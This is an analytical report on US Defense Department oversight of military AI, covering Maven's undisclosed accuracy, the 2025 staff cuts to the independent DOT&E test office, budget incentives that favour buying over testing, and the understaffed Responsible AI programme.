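All of this rests on what officials told GAO about NGA's programme, and the same habits may not govern Palantir's platform. DOD has one main supplier there, and leaving is becoming harder. Stanley said that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*). An agency that has retired the alternatives may find it impractical to drop a system that tests badly, even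 if it keeps the formal authority to do so.

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven became so successful because it had very little structure, and that it would not have grown as it did had it become a programme of record earlier. This plausibly explains Maven's popularity, but users of a detector rarely learn what it missed, so popularity is weak evidence of accuracy. Becoming a programme of record also requires a large amount of other work on doctrine, organisation, training and facilities. A written accuracy requirement for one model is a much smaller burden, and Probasco's argument gives little reason to think it would have slowed Maven down. She also said that Maven lacked formal training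 and had a shortage of computing power because it was not yet a programme of record.

### What the public can know about its accuracy

DOD officials describe Maven's performance mostly by volume. Terrill reported that they say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the campaign against Iran. Stanley said in September that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Neither he nor Mazol gave an accuracy rate in the remarks Harper reported.

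Like TSA's tally of passengers it referred for extra screening, these counts show how often people acted on the system's output but not how often the output was right. At this scale, even a small error rate matters. A hypothetical 1% error rate across 13,000 targets would mean 130 mistaken strikes. Stanley's figure also does not show how many of the targets Maven's models found and how many came from human analysts or other intelligence.

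Tracing a mistaken strike to the software would also be difficult. The error might lie in a detection, an out-of-date record in a data feed, a recommendation, or the judgement of the officer who approved the attack. Investigators could separate these causes only if DOD had kept records of each step and set a standard for judging each one.

Some of the missing information may be classified. The inspector general issued a classified evaluation of Project Maven in November 2019. A second classified evaluation, the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, followed on 10 February 2026. The public knows of it from entries such as the one in DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a 29 June memo announcing a check on recommendations still open from five earlier evaluations, including the joint evaluation.

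From this, an outsider can infer that the evaluators recommended changes at NGA and that at least one recommendation was still open more than four months later. That is not long for a large agency, so it is weak evidence of neglect. Outsiders cannot tell from the title whether the evaluators measured how often Maven's models are wrong or only examined how NGA runs the programme. The public also cannot tell whether NGA's new performance requirements are in force, or whether the models meet them.

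DOD has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who knew that the models often miss launchers under netting would use more netting. But it could say whether the current version had passed a test against a fixed requirement without publishing the score or the conditions. When reporters asked about the platform in spring 2026, DOD declined to comment, citing operational security. A former senior defence official pointed out to DefenseScoop that the department was publishing videos of its strikes on Iran at the time.

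### The promise of testing standards

In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered DOD to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. He wrote that this would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability. When he issued the memo, Palantir had held its contract for the platform for almost two years.

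Feinberg's memo, which contains almost two dozen instructions, moves administration and oversight of the platform from NGA to CDAO and puts all its contracts under an Army agreement. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on the project, told DefenseScoop that in theory nothing would change for NGA's own Maven programme, but that this needed checking. Still, the move takes the platform away from the agency whose officials told GAO how they had learned to write requirements, so the transfer depends on the kind of written procedures the inspector general asked for in 2022.

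Feinberg also allowed DOD's research and engineering office to change the timetable if any transition task would "negatively impact delivery of [Maven Smart System] capability to the warfighter". That is sensible for a system in use in a war, but it also means officials could postpone testing that interfered with delivery. Probasco called the timetable aggressive for a programme that had grown so much so quickly, and a former senior defence official asked how DOD could know that the system was secure.

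Accountability was no clearer by the autumn. DOD had renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (24 November 2026), Vincent mentioned Feinberg's order but did not say whether DOD had completed the change to a programme of record. The office's website named only its head and his deputy. DOD spokespersons declined to confirm who was directing the Maven Smart System, and an anonymous source told Vincent that the Army colonel who had directed it no longer held the post.

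## The Pentagon's independent test office after the 2025 cuts

Less than a year before Feinberg called for rigorous testing of Maven, DOD cut most of the staff of DOT&E, its independent test office. DOT&E covers weapons and other major systems, and AI is only part of its work, but it wrote DOD's manual for operational tests of AI. The cuts show why an agency can find money for a new system more easily than for the people who check it.

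### Why Congress made the office independent

The armed services run operational tests of the weapons they buy, and a bad result can endanger a programme they have defended for years. Many senior officials dislike rigorous tests for this reason, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after notorious failures. Troops had received the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and it failed in combat, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group (POGO, 2026). The Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

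The services still plan and run the tests. DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes, assigns an "action officer" to follow each one, and gives its own assessment to the defence secretary and Congress. Under US law, a major programme must complete operational testing before it can go beyond a small initial production run. In 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, Congress also put DOT&E in charge of live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see how well it protects its crew (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). DOT&E cannot cancel a weapon, so its influence depends on whether the people who can cancel one read its reports and act on them.

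By 2024 DOT&E was adapting this system to AI, and that December it issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which explains how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Programmes must assemble test data that share no examples with the training data, and must not show them to the developers. The data must include conditions unlike those in training, and the collection should grow over time. Testers must try the model inside the complete system with its users, and after it enters service they must keep testing as often as developers change it. A weapon that gets a new model every few months therefore needs far more testing than one whose design stays fixed.

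The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, until test methods for them mature. DOT&E had a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies that worked on such problems. Its acting head helped sponsor Freeman and Kerr's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a research project at Virginia Tech.

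### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He ordered DOT&E to drop every function the law did not require and shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military positions. Officials had seven days to give notice to all other civilian staff and end DOT&E's contracts for outside personnel. The office's senior executives went on leave immediately, and Hegseth put the Navy's deputy for testing, Carroll Quade, in charge. DOT&E could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy defense secretary. Hegseth expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

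GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian positions in each part of the office.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
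| Sum of these units | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press reports on the same audit put the total before the cut at 126 positions, not 89. The table appears to omit two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one for networked systems, space and missile defence and the other for emerging technologies. They probably account for the missing 37 positions, since the table's sums for June and January match the totals reported for the whole office.

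DOT&E had filled 106 of its 126 positions, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). At the time of the order, a defence official counted only 82 civilians and 12 military personnel (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025)). Because the office had fewer people than positions, early reports described a cut of just over half, although authorised civilian positions fell by 76%.

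DOT&E had regained 15 positions by September 2025 (Military Times, 2026) but still had only 45 the following January. Ten of the 15 went to space and cyber. Land warfare had five positions, down from 19 before the order. GAO's table lists no successor to the emerging-technologies directorate. Other units may have taken on some of its work, but they had fewer people to do it.

### The argument over redundancy

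Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The concern is reasonable, since the services already run the tests, the law requires DOT&E to oversee only major programmes, and each extra reviewer can add delay. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the cut could speed up fielding but warned that it might remove independent oversight. In November 2025 Hegseth went further and declared speed of delivery the organising principle of weapons buying.

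However, Congress created the overlap on purpose, because the services are the buyers. Removing the second check makes sense only if the services can be trusted to report their own failures, and DOT&E exists because they did not always do so. In their August letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross also referred to the services reducing their own test capabilities, and asked for the studies behind the order and the $300 million estimate. They wrote that, as of May 2026, DOD had not justified the reorganisation or delivered the analysis of its effects that Congress required.

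Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during the first Trump administration, warned that the office would be unable to meet its obligations to Congress (CBS News). Behler knew how much work the law required, though former directors tend to defend their old offices.

DOD could also speed up its programmes by involving testers earlier, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) recommended. Finding a flaw in a prototype is usually cheaper than finding it in a production model. DOD's policies for the two routes that account for most of its weapons spending largely omitted early tester involvement. By August 2026, DOD had carried out none of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to the Warren letter. A smaller DOT&E makes early involvement harder, because each remaining tester has more programmes to join.

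### What GAO found a year later

Between January and June 2026, GAO examined the reorganisation. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests. Action officers told the auditors they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They reported a particular shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radar and radio.

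Ending the contracts also left action officers without access to DOD's raw test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research organisation that manages the data, had stopped work. DOT&E lost some of the secure rooms where staff can work on classified programmes.

The order also weakened the office's standing. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service, and ranked roughly with two-star generals. DOT&E replaced them with action officers who did the deputies' work on top of their own and supervised nobody. An action officer who needs data from a reluctant programme now has less senior support. Amy Henninger, director since 23 March 2026 according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*, told GAO that she was working to turn the deputy roles into senior supervisory posts.

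DOT&E's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. According to GAO, some programmes had finished testing, others had been cancelled or merged, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts did not cause all of the fall. Auditors cannot easily tell whether DOT&E dropped a programme in that last group because the risk was low or because the office lacked staff.

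POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that the number of programmes marked for operational testing fell from 251 to 152 between May and August 2025. GAO appears to count the whole list, which also includes programmes marked for live-fire testing. Both counts fell by more than 90.

The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. Before the cut, DOT&E had about 2.1 programmes for every authorised civilian position. Afterwards, with 173 programmes and 45 positions, it had about 3.8. This ratio is only a rough measure of workload, because it counts administrators but not military staff or contractors. Including contractors would probably make the increase larger, since the order ended their support.

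Coverage was thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, a procurement route that lets programmes skip many of the usual steps to deliver a prototype or working system sooner. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, or about 14%. Because this figure is for a single date, it does not show whether coverage had fallen. Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand coverage. The law does not explicitly place middle-tier efforts under DOT&E's oversight, and action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider changing the law to include these efforts.

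GAO found a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a weapon that had reached them with a flaw DOT&E would have caught. Much of its evidence about this risk came from action officers, who had an interest in getting more colleagues, although the staffing figures and the loss of data access do not depend on their opinions. The lack of a confirmed failure is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm, because most weapons take years to reach troops and, with less testing, DOD is less likely to discover a flaw before someone uses the weapon in combat.

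### How budgets favour buying over testing

The cut to DOT&E fits a broader pattern in government budgeting. A weapon or software programme usually has its own funding, which the service that wants it, the company that sells it and the members of Congress whose constituents build it all have reasons to defend every year. A test office has no product to sell, and its benefit is hard to show because it consists of problems avoided.

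Suppose testers find a flaw that costs $200 million to fix before production and would have cost $1.2 billion to fix afterwards. Finding it early saves $1 billion, more than three years' worth of the $300 million that Hegseth expected to save annually. But that saving never appears in any account, while the fix appears as a delay and an extra $200 million cost that the programme's supporters can blame on the testers.

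Congress appropriates funds each year and specifies what agencies may use them for. DOD has separate funds for developing, buying and operating systems, and it normally has two years to commit development money, three years for most purchases and one year for operations. Programmes generally pay for tests before fielding out of their development money, so a manager whose costs are rising can save money by shortening the tests that might embarrass the programme.

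This division works fairly well for a tank, which engineers design, factories build and soldiers then drive for decades. Developers keep changing AI software after people start using it, so its stages are less distinct. Once a model is in service, a new test may have to compete with licences, computing and user support for operating money. Since fiscal year 2021, Congress has let a small number of software programmes use a single fund for all three purposes. The single fund makes repeated tests easier to pay for but does not oblige anyone to run them.

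When Congress has not agreed a budget by 1 October, the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps money flowing at about the previous year's rate and generally bars new programmes. An agency then has to wait to set up a test team or start a new AI programme. It may still be able to obtain AI through an existing contract, but that contract may have no terms for testing, as FEMA found with its planning tool. A continuing resolution in November 2025 gave DOT&E some protection by pausing layoffs across the government, but the office had already issued six rounds of notices.

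The reconciliation act of July 2025, a tax and spending law, gave DOD about $150 billion outside the annual budget, including money for AI. An agency can spend such a one-off sum on hardware and licences, but a permanent tester needs a salary after the money runs out. Congress can still use one-off money to pay for checking. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025), a senator pointed out that the same law provided money to speed up DOD's financial audits.

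All this makes a test office an easy target when leaders want savings. Cutting it saves money immediately, while the resulting costs may appear years later in other offices' repair budgets. But savings alone are a weak explanation for the cut, because the $300 million is only 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion DOD later proposed for 2027.

The budget process left DOT&E with few defenders, but it cannot explain the timing of officials' decision to cut the office either, because DOT&E had survived under broadly the same rules for four decades. Albon's (2025) *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* cites anonymous sources who said the decision was partly a response to DOT&E's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. A general drive for smaller government was also under way, and DOD cut about 10% of its civilian positions in 2025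 without a plan to assess the effects (Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026)). The 76% cut to DOT&E was far out of proportion to that.

Congress is the office's main defender. In the past, lawmakers asked DOT&E to add particular programmes to its list and paid for the extra work. After the cut, they passed a law requiring DOD to request "sufficient" money for the office to do its duties, but this is hard to enforce because DOD dislikes the office and also decides what is sufficient. Lawmakers also asked for a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing the 2026 appropriations act, but DOD had not delivered it by May.

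Lawmakers and the public also use DOT&E's annual reports to argue over which weapons deserve money. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website. DOD called this a security measure, and an official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. This is plausibly a danger, since AI can combine details scattered across many reports. But the removal hinders American voters more than foreign intelligence services, because the reports were unclassified and anyone could have copied them during the years they were public. POGO found the files still on DOD's website on 17 August and republished them.

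### Spending before the money expires

Expiring budgets can also push agencies into hasty purchases. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) tested this idea on US federal contracts in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* They reasoned that an agency unsure of its needs will save money early in the year in case something urgent comes up. If nothing does, it must spend the remainder before the deadline or lose it, and will accept projects it would have rejected months earlier.

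NBER's *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that the two economists examined 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009. Agencies spent 8.7% of the year's money in the last week, 4.9 times as much as in an average week during the rest of the year.

A surge in year-end spending does not prove waste, because some contracts take most of a year to negotiate. So the economists also looked at quality, using ratings that agencies' chief information officers gave to 686 major IT projects worth $130 billion. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) reports that 25.79% of projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3.04% of those that began earlier. The odds of a lower score were at least 2.3 times as high for last-week projects.

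Since 1992, the Justice Department has been able to carry over up to 4% of its annual funds for IT and related projects. It spent 3.4% of its IT money in the last week of the year, but 9.3% of its other money, which was about to expire. Because the same officials spent both kinds of money, the difference is good evidence that the deadline causes the rush. The evidence on quality is much thinner, because only one of the department's 15 IT projects came from the last week, though it got the best rating.

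The study is limited as evidence about AI because its data predate the AI boom and its ratings record officials' opinions of projects, not tests of whether the software worked. The mechanism should still apply strongly to software subscriptions, because an agency can buy a thousand more chatbot licences in the last week of September but cannot recruit a tester or design and run an operational test in that time. If it does, leftover money would tend to increase adoption without increasing evaluation, though Liebman and Mahoney did not test that prediction.

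Chicago Booth's *A Simple Way to Reduce Wasteful Government Spending* describes a proposal to let agencies carry money into the next year. In the model behind the proposal, an agency with this freedom could achieve as much with 87 cents as it now does with a dollar. Agencies would probably refuse, according to the article, unless Congress promised not to cut their later budgets by the amount saved. Carrying money over would give a buyer time to test an AI product before committing to it, but the buyer would still have to want to test it.

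## The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, 2021 to 2026

The law requires DOT&E to oversee only major programmes, so it never reviews many smaller AI projects. DOD's Responsible AI programme is meant to make all of the department's AI projects safe and trustworthy, whatever their size. A division of CDAO runs the programme. GAO reported in October 2026 that seven of the division's ten posts were empty and that nearly half of the programme's tasks were unfinished. The upheaval of 2025 cannot fully explain this, because DOD had been missing its own AI policy deadlines since 2021.

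### Five principles and 64 tasks

DOD adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks restated them on 26 May 2021 in the memo *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021). People must use judgement and stay accountable for AI ("responsible"), and DOD must take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias ("equitable"). The relevant staff must understand how the AI works and be able to audit its methods and data ("traceable"). AI must have well-defined uses, and DOD must test it for those uses throughout its life ("reliable"). People must also be able to switch it off when it misbehaves ("governable"). Maven's early contracts did not meet the standard for reliable AI, because they did not state what each model had to do.

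Hicks then set six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice.

- Governance: bodies and procedures for oversight, both across DOD and in each component (a military service, command or defence agency).
- Warfighter trust: training, and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and policies for managing risk while DOD develops, buys and uses a system.
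- Requirements validation: building Responsible AI into the requirements a system has to meet.
- Responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with allies, universities, companies and other agencies.
- AI workforce: hiring, training and keeping people who can do all this.

If DOD had carried out the tenets on trust, requirements and workforce, it would now have most of the evaluation capacity it lacks. But Hicks assigned no money to them. She created a Responsible AI Working Council, whose members were colonels or civilians of similar rank from the services, the Joint Staff, DOT&E, the inspector general's office and about a dozen other offices. The council had 150 days, until October 2021, to finish an implementation plan. DOD published the plan, known as the Pathway, in June 2022. In the meantime it had merged the council's parent organisation, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, with three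 others to form CDAO.

The Pathway contains 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, each assigned to an office. CDAO writes the guidance and policies, and the components carry them out. According to GAO, the components must also find the people and money themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was naming their Responsible AI leads. CDAO offers them a voluntary toolkit for checking projects against the principles. The programme has weak legal standing because its tenets came in a memo and not in a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's 2026 review, explained in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She said people who build AI at DOD nevertheless understood that the tenets mattered.

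### What GAO found in 2026

GAO published its review of the programme on 14 October 2026 after two years of work. According to the auditors, a 2023 memo on resources had authorised ten positions for the Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring.

CDAO officials also said that DOD had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, or 126 for each person in the division. If all ten posts had been filled, the ratio would have been about 38. The division does not check every system itself, so these ratios reflect its capacity to advise, not how much testing DOD does. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials were still collecting data and expected the true number of use cases to be higher,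 so both ratios are probably too low.

CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) as unfinished in April 2026, almost four years after the Pathway came out. Naming a Responsible AI lead counts equally with building a department-wide testing framework in this total. Offices tend to finish the easy tasks first, so the remaining 29 may well contain more than 45% of the work.

The council, which exists to help components share methods and solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials at four components had problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff struggled to coordinate its work on the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight system. CDAO officials blamed competing priorities, including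 a generative AI toolkit.

The council began meeting again while GAO was auditing the programme, though nobody has shown that the audit was the reason. It still has no charter that sets its members' duties or how often they meet. GAO recommended that CDAO write one, since nothing prevents the meetings from stopping again when members get busy.

### A survey of ten AI projects

Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten components about one AI use case each. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and NGA. The use cases included software that recognises targets automatically and "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The table combines the results reported by EconoTimes and NPR.

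| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |

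Components had made more progress on oversight committees than on requirements. Setting up a committee takes a document and a few meetings, but a project subject to a requirement has to decide how well its system must perform and pay for the tests.

Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain why the three officials did not know about monitoring. But monitoring is easier to arrange before deployment. Somebody has to secure access to the system's outputs, find people to check a sample of them and pay those people every year. A project that leaves this until after the contract is signed may find that it cannot make the vendor cooperate, as FEMA did with its planning tool.

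The answers about risk are harder to interpret, because the four components that had identified no operational risks may have chosen harmless projects or may not have looked carefully for risks.

The answers don't measure how often a system is wrong. The officials who gave them were involved in building the systems and had reason to present their projects favourably, so their admissions of gaps are more convincing than their assurances. The seven who expected continuous monitoring were describing plans, which a project can drop when money runs short.

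GAO warned that the results do not generalise. Even if it had drawn the ten projects at random from the 378, finding four without matching requirements would be consistent with anywhere from about 12% to 74% of DOD's projects lacking them. The survey is better evidence of what obstructs the work. A Marine Corps respondent wrote that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny. This is a problem for teams working on secret systems, because they cannot simply copy details of those systems onto an unclassified network to use the tools there.

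An Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms and characteristics of their proprietary models. This lack of disclosure undermines even a well-funded test. DOT&E's manual requires that test data share no examples with the training data, and an agency that does not know what a vendor trained its model on can be sure of this only if it collects new data the vendor has never had.

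Officials told GAO that better access to experts on the guidelines, or to staff familiar with them, would help them use AI responsibly. The division they would naturally ask has seven vacant posts.

### Late policies before 2025

DOD was also late in writing rules for buying AI. GAO reported in June 2023 that DOD had no department-wide guidance and no firm plan or timeline for producing any. The Army, Navy and Air Force had none either, although their officials said it would help. Individual offices had written informal advice, some of it for Tradewind, a marketplace that CDAO oversees to speed up AI purchases. GAO also asked 13 private companies how they bought AI, and some stressed that buyers should settle intellectual property and data rights while negotiating the contract. Maven's officials later had a lot of trouble over these rights.

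GAO recommended that DOD issue department-wide guidance first, then separate guidance for each of the three military departments. DOD agreed, but in this order a delay to the first document could delay the other three. In February 2025 the Navy told GAO that it would update its guidance within 90 days of CDAO issuing its AI strategy, and that several of its commands were starting to draft their own policies while they waited. The Air Force was also waiting for CDAO and expected to finish by January 2026. The Army had given no date. In May 2025, almost two years after the recommendation, CDAO had a draft framework for buyers under internal review.

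GAO also found in December 2023 that DOD could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that required AI skills, although DOD had named AI expertise as a strategic priority in 2018. DOD had defined AI work roles but had not entered them in its personnel databases, made anyone responsible for doing so or set a deadline. Without these records, DOD cannot tell how many of its people could test an AI system or how many more it needs. In August 2024 it promised to finish entering the work roles by September 2026 and to complete other steps by March 2027, and said it would need extra money. As of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update.

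CDAO's own authority was unclear for even longer. In February 2022, Hicks ordered DOD to issue a charter for the new office by 1 June. The DoD Inspector General (2024) found that the charter was still a draft in June 2024, as was an instruction meant to contain DOD's main AI policy. Officials said that many parts of DOD had to agree to the charter and that the office that publishes policies was short of staff.

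The evaluators found more than 60 official documents that still assigned duties to the four organisations DOD had merged into CDAO. The drafts would have replaced or cancelled only six of those documents. CDAO and DOD's chief information officer also disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and therefore about which of them was responsible for some of it. Officials in the military services would have had trouble finding out whose AI rules to follow.

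CDAO disputed part of this, saying that it already had guidance for carrying out its AI strategy and was following it. It conceded that DOD might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but wanted the evaluators to blame DOD's "organizationally siloed structure" instead. They refused because they had no evidence for that explanation.

The delay also limited oversight of what CDAO was buying. The inspector general had planned to examine how the office buys and develops AI, but narrowed the evaluation to strategy and policy after finding basic documents missing, and left the purchases for a possible later evaluation.

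### Which recommendations remain open

The table lists the recommendations from these four audits, with the date of the latest update in the auditors' accounts.

| Source | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, June 2023 | Issue department-wide guidance on buying AI | Partly done (May 2025) |
| GAO, June 2023 | Issue guidance for the Army, Navy and Air Force (three recommendations) | Open (November 2024 to March 2025) |
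| GAO, December 2023 | Give someone responsibility for identifying the AI workforce, and set a timeline (two recommendations) | Open (September 2025) |
| GAO, December 2023 | Bring DOD's personnel plan into line with its AI goals | Partly done (September 2025) |
| DoD Inspector General, November 2024 | Publish a plan for carrying out the AI strategy | Done |
| DoD Inspector General, November 2024 | Issue CDAO's charter and the AI policy instruction | Open (November 2024) |
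| GAO, October 2026 | Write a charter for the Responsible AI council | Open (October 2026) |
| GAO, October 2026 | Address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs | Open (October 2026) |

Some of these entries may be out of date. GAO's 2026 report cites a charter for CDAO, so DOD has evidently issued one since the inspector general's evaluation. GAO also noted that earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and suggested that Congress consider ordering DOD to carry them out. On 29 June 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened the follow-up evaluation that also covers Maven.

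DOD does finish some of this work. The plan that satisfied the inspector general also set up an annual review of the AI strategy, which met an older GAO recommendation. But CDAO could write that plan largely by itself, while the open recommendations mostly require DOD to hire people, sort its personnel records or get several organisations to agree.

### Promotion and checking in one office

CDAO's main job conflicts with evaluating AI, which is a deeper problem than understaffing. In February 2022, DOD assigned it to lead AI strategy and policy, break down barriers to adoption, provide shared infrastructure and spread solutions that worked. CDAO's *Organization* web page defines its mission as accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI. Officials told GAO that even the Responsible AI Division was tasked with accelerating adoption, by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing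 and monitoring, and with streamlining policy barriers. Mandatory testing helps build that trust but can look like an obstacle to streamlining.

If CDAO had one engineer free for three months, the engineer could either connect a popular tool to another network or measure how often the tool is wrong. Connecting it would add thousands of users, which the office could report to its leaders. Testing it might show that the tool works, which would change nothing visible, or that it does not, which would embarrass the office and delay its project. A manager can choose the connection every time without deciding that testing is unimportant.

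CDAO also has little leverage over components that skip testing and monitoring. Components pay for this work themselves, and CDAO cannot fund services that are willing to do it or withhold money from those that are not. Services weigh its guidance against their other needs, and their programme managers answer to their own commanders about deadlines.

DOD weakened CDAO's position further in August 2025. The office had reported directly to the deputy defense secretary, an arrangement Hicks made to give it more power. Her successor, Steve Feinberg, had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead, in order to deliver AI faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the change "an effective demotion". The division's staff are now one layer of management further from a leader who can overrule a reluctant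 service. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DOD, had earlier reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly thought this had limited its influence, and Congress ordered that its director report directly to the defense secretary.

Both sides of the public argument about the move focused on adoption. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the move signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, replied in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had made AI more prominent. He said the office no longer had to run its own business administration and could concentrate on delivering "capability to the warfighter". His measures of success were the seven projects that Defense Secretary Hegseth had assigned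 to CDAO in January 2026, in a strategy that also redefined Responsible AI. One project, Ender's Foundry, is intended to speed up simulation and testing with AI, so testing remains on the office's agenda, but as a way to move faster.

DOD responds that Responsible AI and fast adoption support each other. According to the Pathway, Responsible AI builds trust and accuracy, which speeds adoption by overcoming people's hesitation. GAO accepts much of this, arguing that DOD must develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently". The argument is plausible for a pilot who will not fly with software they have seen fail, or for a commander who has heard of a bad strike. Putting testers near developers also lets the testers see a system early.

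The argument is weaker where users cannot see the errors. People may trust a system because it is convenient or because their commander uses it, and in that case testing does not increase adoption and may reduce it. Maven's users doubled in the first nine months of 2026, although seven of the division's ten posts were empty at the start of that period. More testing might have brought in still more users, but an office that judges itself by adoption would have seen no sign that it needed to fill those posts.

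The conflict does not explain everything. According to EconoTimes, the work that crowded out the council included a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, so CDAO neglected one kind of oversight partly to do another. It seems more likely that the office was short of staff than that it was opposed to oversight. Moving the division out of CDAO would not guarantee better results either, since DOT&E was independent by law and still lost most of its staff.

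DOD agreed with both of GAO's October recommendations in an email. NPR found that it had carried out neither by 22 October, though only eight days had passed, and DOD did not answer when asked for a date. A charter could at least ensure that the council continues to meet, and seven more people could answer many of the components' questions. The division would still have no say over the services' money, and its parent office would still be responsible for speeding up the adoption of the systems the division checks.

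## Generative AI for the whole Pentagon and the 30-day rule

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth gave CDAO seven projects, including GenAI.mil, a website where DOD staff use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. He also asked for the ability to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to track how fast they deployed AI and how much people used it. By September, more than half of the department's three million people had tried GenAI.mil. DOD has disclosed far less about how often the chatbots are wrong.

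### From an Air Force chatbot to GenAI.mil

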